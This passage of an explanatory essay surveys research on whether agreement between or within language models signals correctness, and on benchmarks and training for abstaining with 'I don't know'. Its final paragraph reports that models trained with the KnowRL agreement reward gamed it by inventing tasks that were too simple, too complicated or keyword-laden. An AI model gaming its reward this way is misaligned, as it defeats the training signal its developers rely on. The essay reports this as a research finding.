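If two models each accept a quarter of the false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept 6.25% of the false claims. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this rate of false agreement to 13%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 11.1%. The researchers measured these average correlations within and between model families, respectively, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. The measured rate of false agreement fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9%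 between them, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A model that accepts both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. But if they both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are wrong but consistent, so the check misses the error. A missing concept can cause this kind of error. For example, two models without a concept of privacy may both accept that publishing a friend's diary is harmless and reject that it is harmful.

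### One model that agrees with itself

Asking one model the same question several times takes less computation. This tests whether the model's answer is stable, but all the samples come from the same trained network, so anything the network failed to learn affects all of them.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples for each run of a question. Agreement was a weak sign of correctness for every model tested. On the science questions, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the runs, and 48% of those answers were wrong. It was more consistent than a smaller version of the model but no more accurate. The smaller version reached that level of agreement less often, and 36% of its answers were wrong when it did.

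In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked a small language model medical exam questions eight times each and measured how often its unanimous answers were wrong. The error rates were 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% on three sets of questions, and 79% on a set of expert-level questions, where the model was weakest.

The researchers then searched for documents that supported other answers, showed them to the model and asked again. The model abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct ones. This shows that new evidence can expose some errors that repeated questions cannot, but even at the highest rate the model kept about three out of four wrong answers.

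They combined this test with a measure of whether the model's eight explanations supported each other. On the first set of questions, the system answered 55% of the unanimous cases and got 9.0% of those wrong, compared with 13.4% without the filter. Choosing the cut-off required questions from the same distribution with known answers, as in conformal prediction.

### Language models that should say "I don't know"

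A language model can also abstain without comparing several answers. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests this with questions that can't be answered as posed, such as a mathematics problem that leaves out a necessary number. The leading models of mid-2025 did badly on most of its datasets. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and training models to reason step by step made them more accurate but worse at abstaining. A carefully written instruction helped models abstain when they should.

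*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that the internal states of reasoning models reflected whether a problem was solvable, but that the models often failed to abstain when it was not. Better training might fix this, but it would not help a model that has no internal sign that anything is wrong.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to output "I don't know", with the reward for abstaining indicated in the prompt. It notes that AbstentionBench does not separate unanswerable questions from those that are merely too hard for the model. The trained model abstains on both, so its benchmark results are hard to interpret. The request to publish a friend's diary differs from both kinds of question, because it is complete and a system without a concept of privacy has no reason to treat it as difficult.

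*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) used agreement as the training signal. Two small models invented tasks and judged eight times whether they could do each one. The reward was the share of judgments that matched the majority. After 30 rounds, scores for telling answerable from unanswerable questions rose from 56 to 63 out of 100 for one model and from 62 to 68 for the other. The models learned to exploit the reward by inventing tasks that were too simple or too complicated, or that contained keywords on which their judgments always agreed, so the researchers had to filter these tasks out. Even with the filters, a model that judged an impossible task feasible all eight times would receive the full reward.
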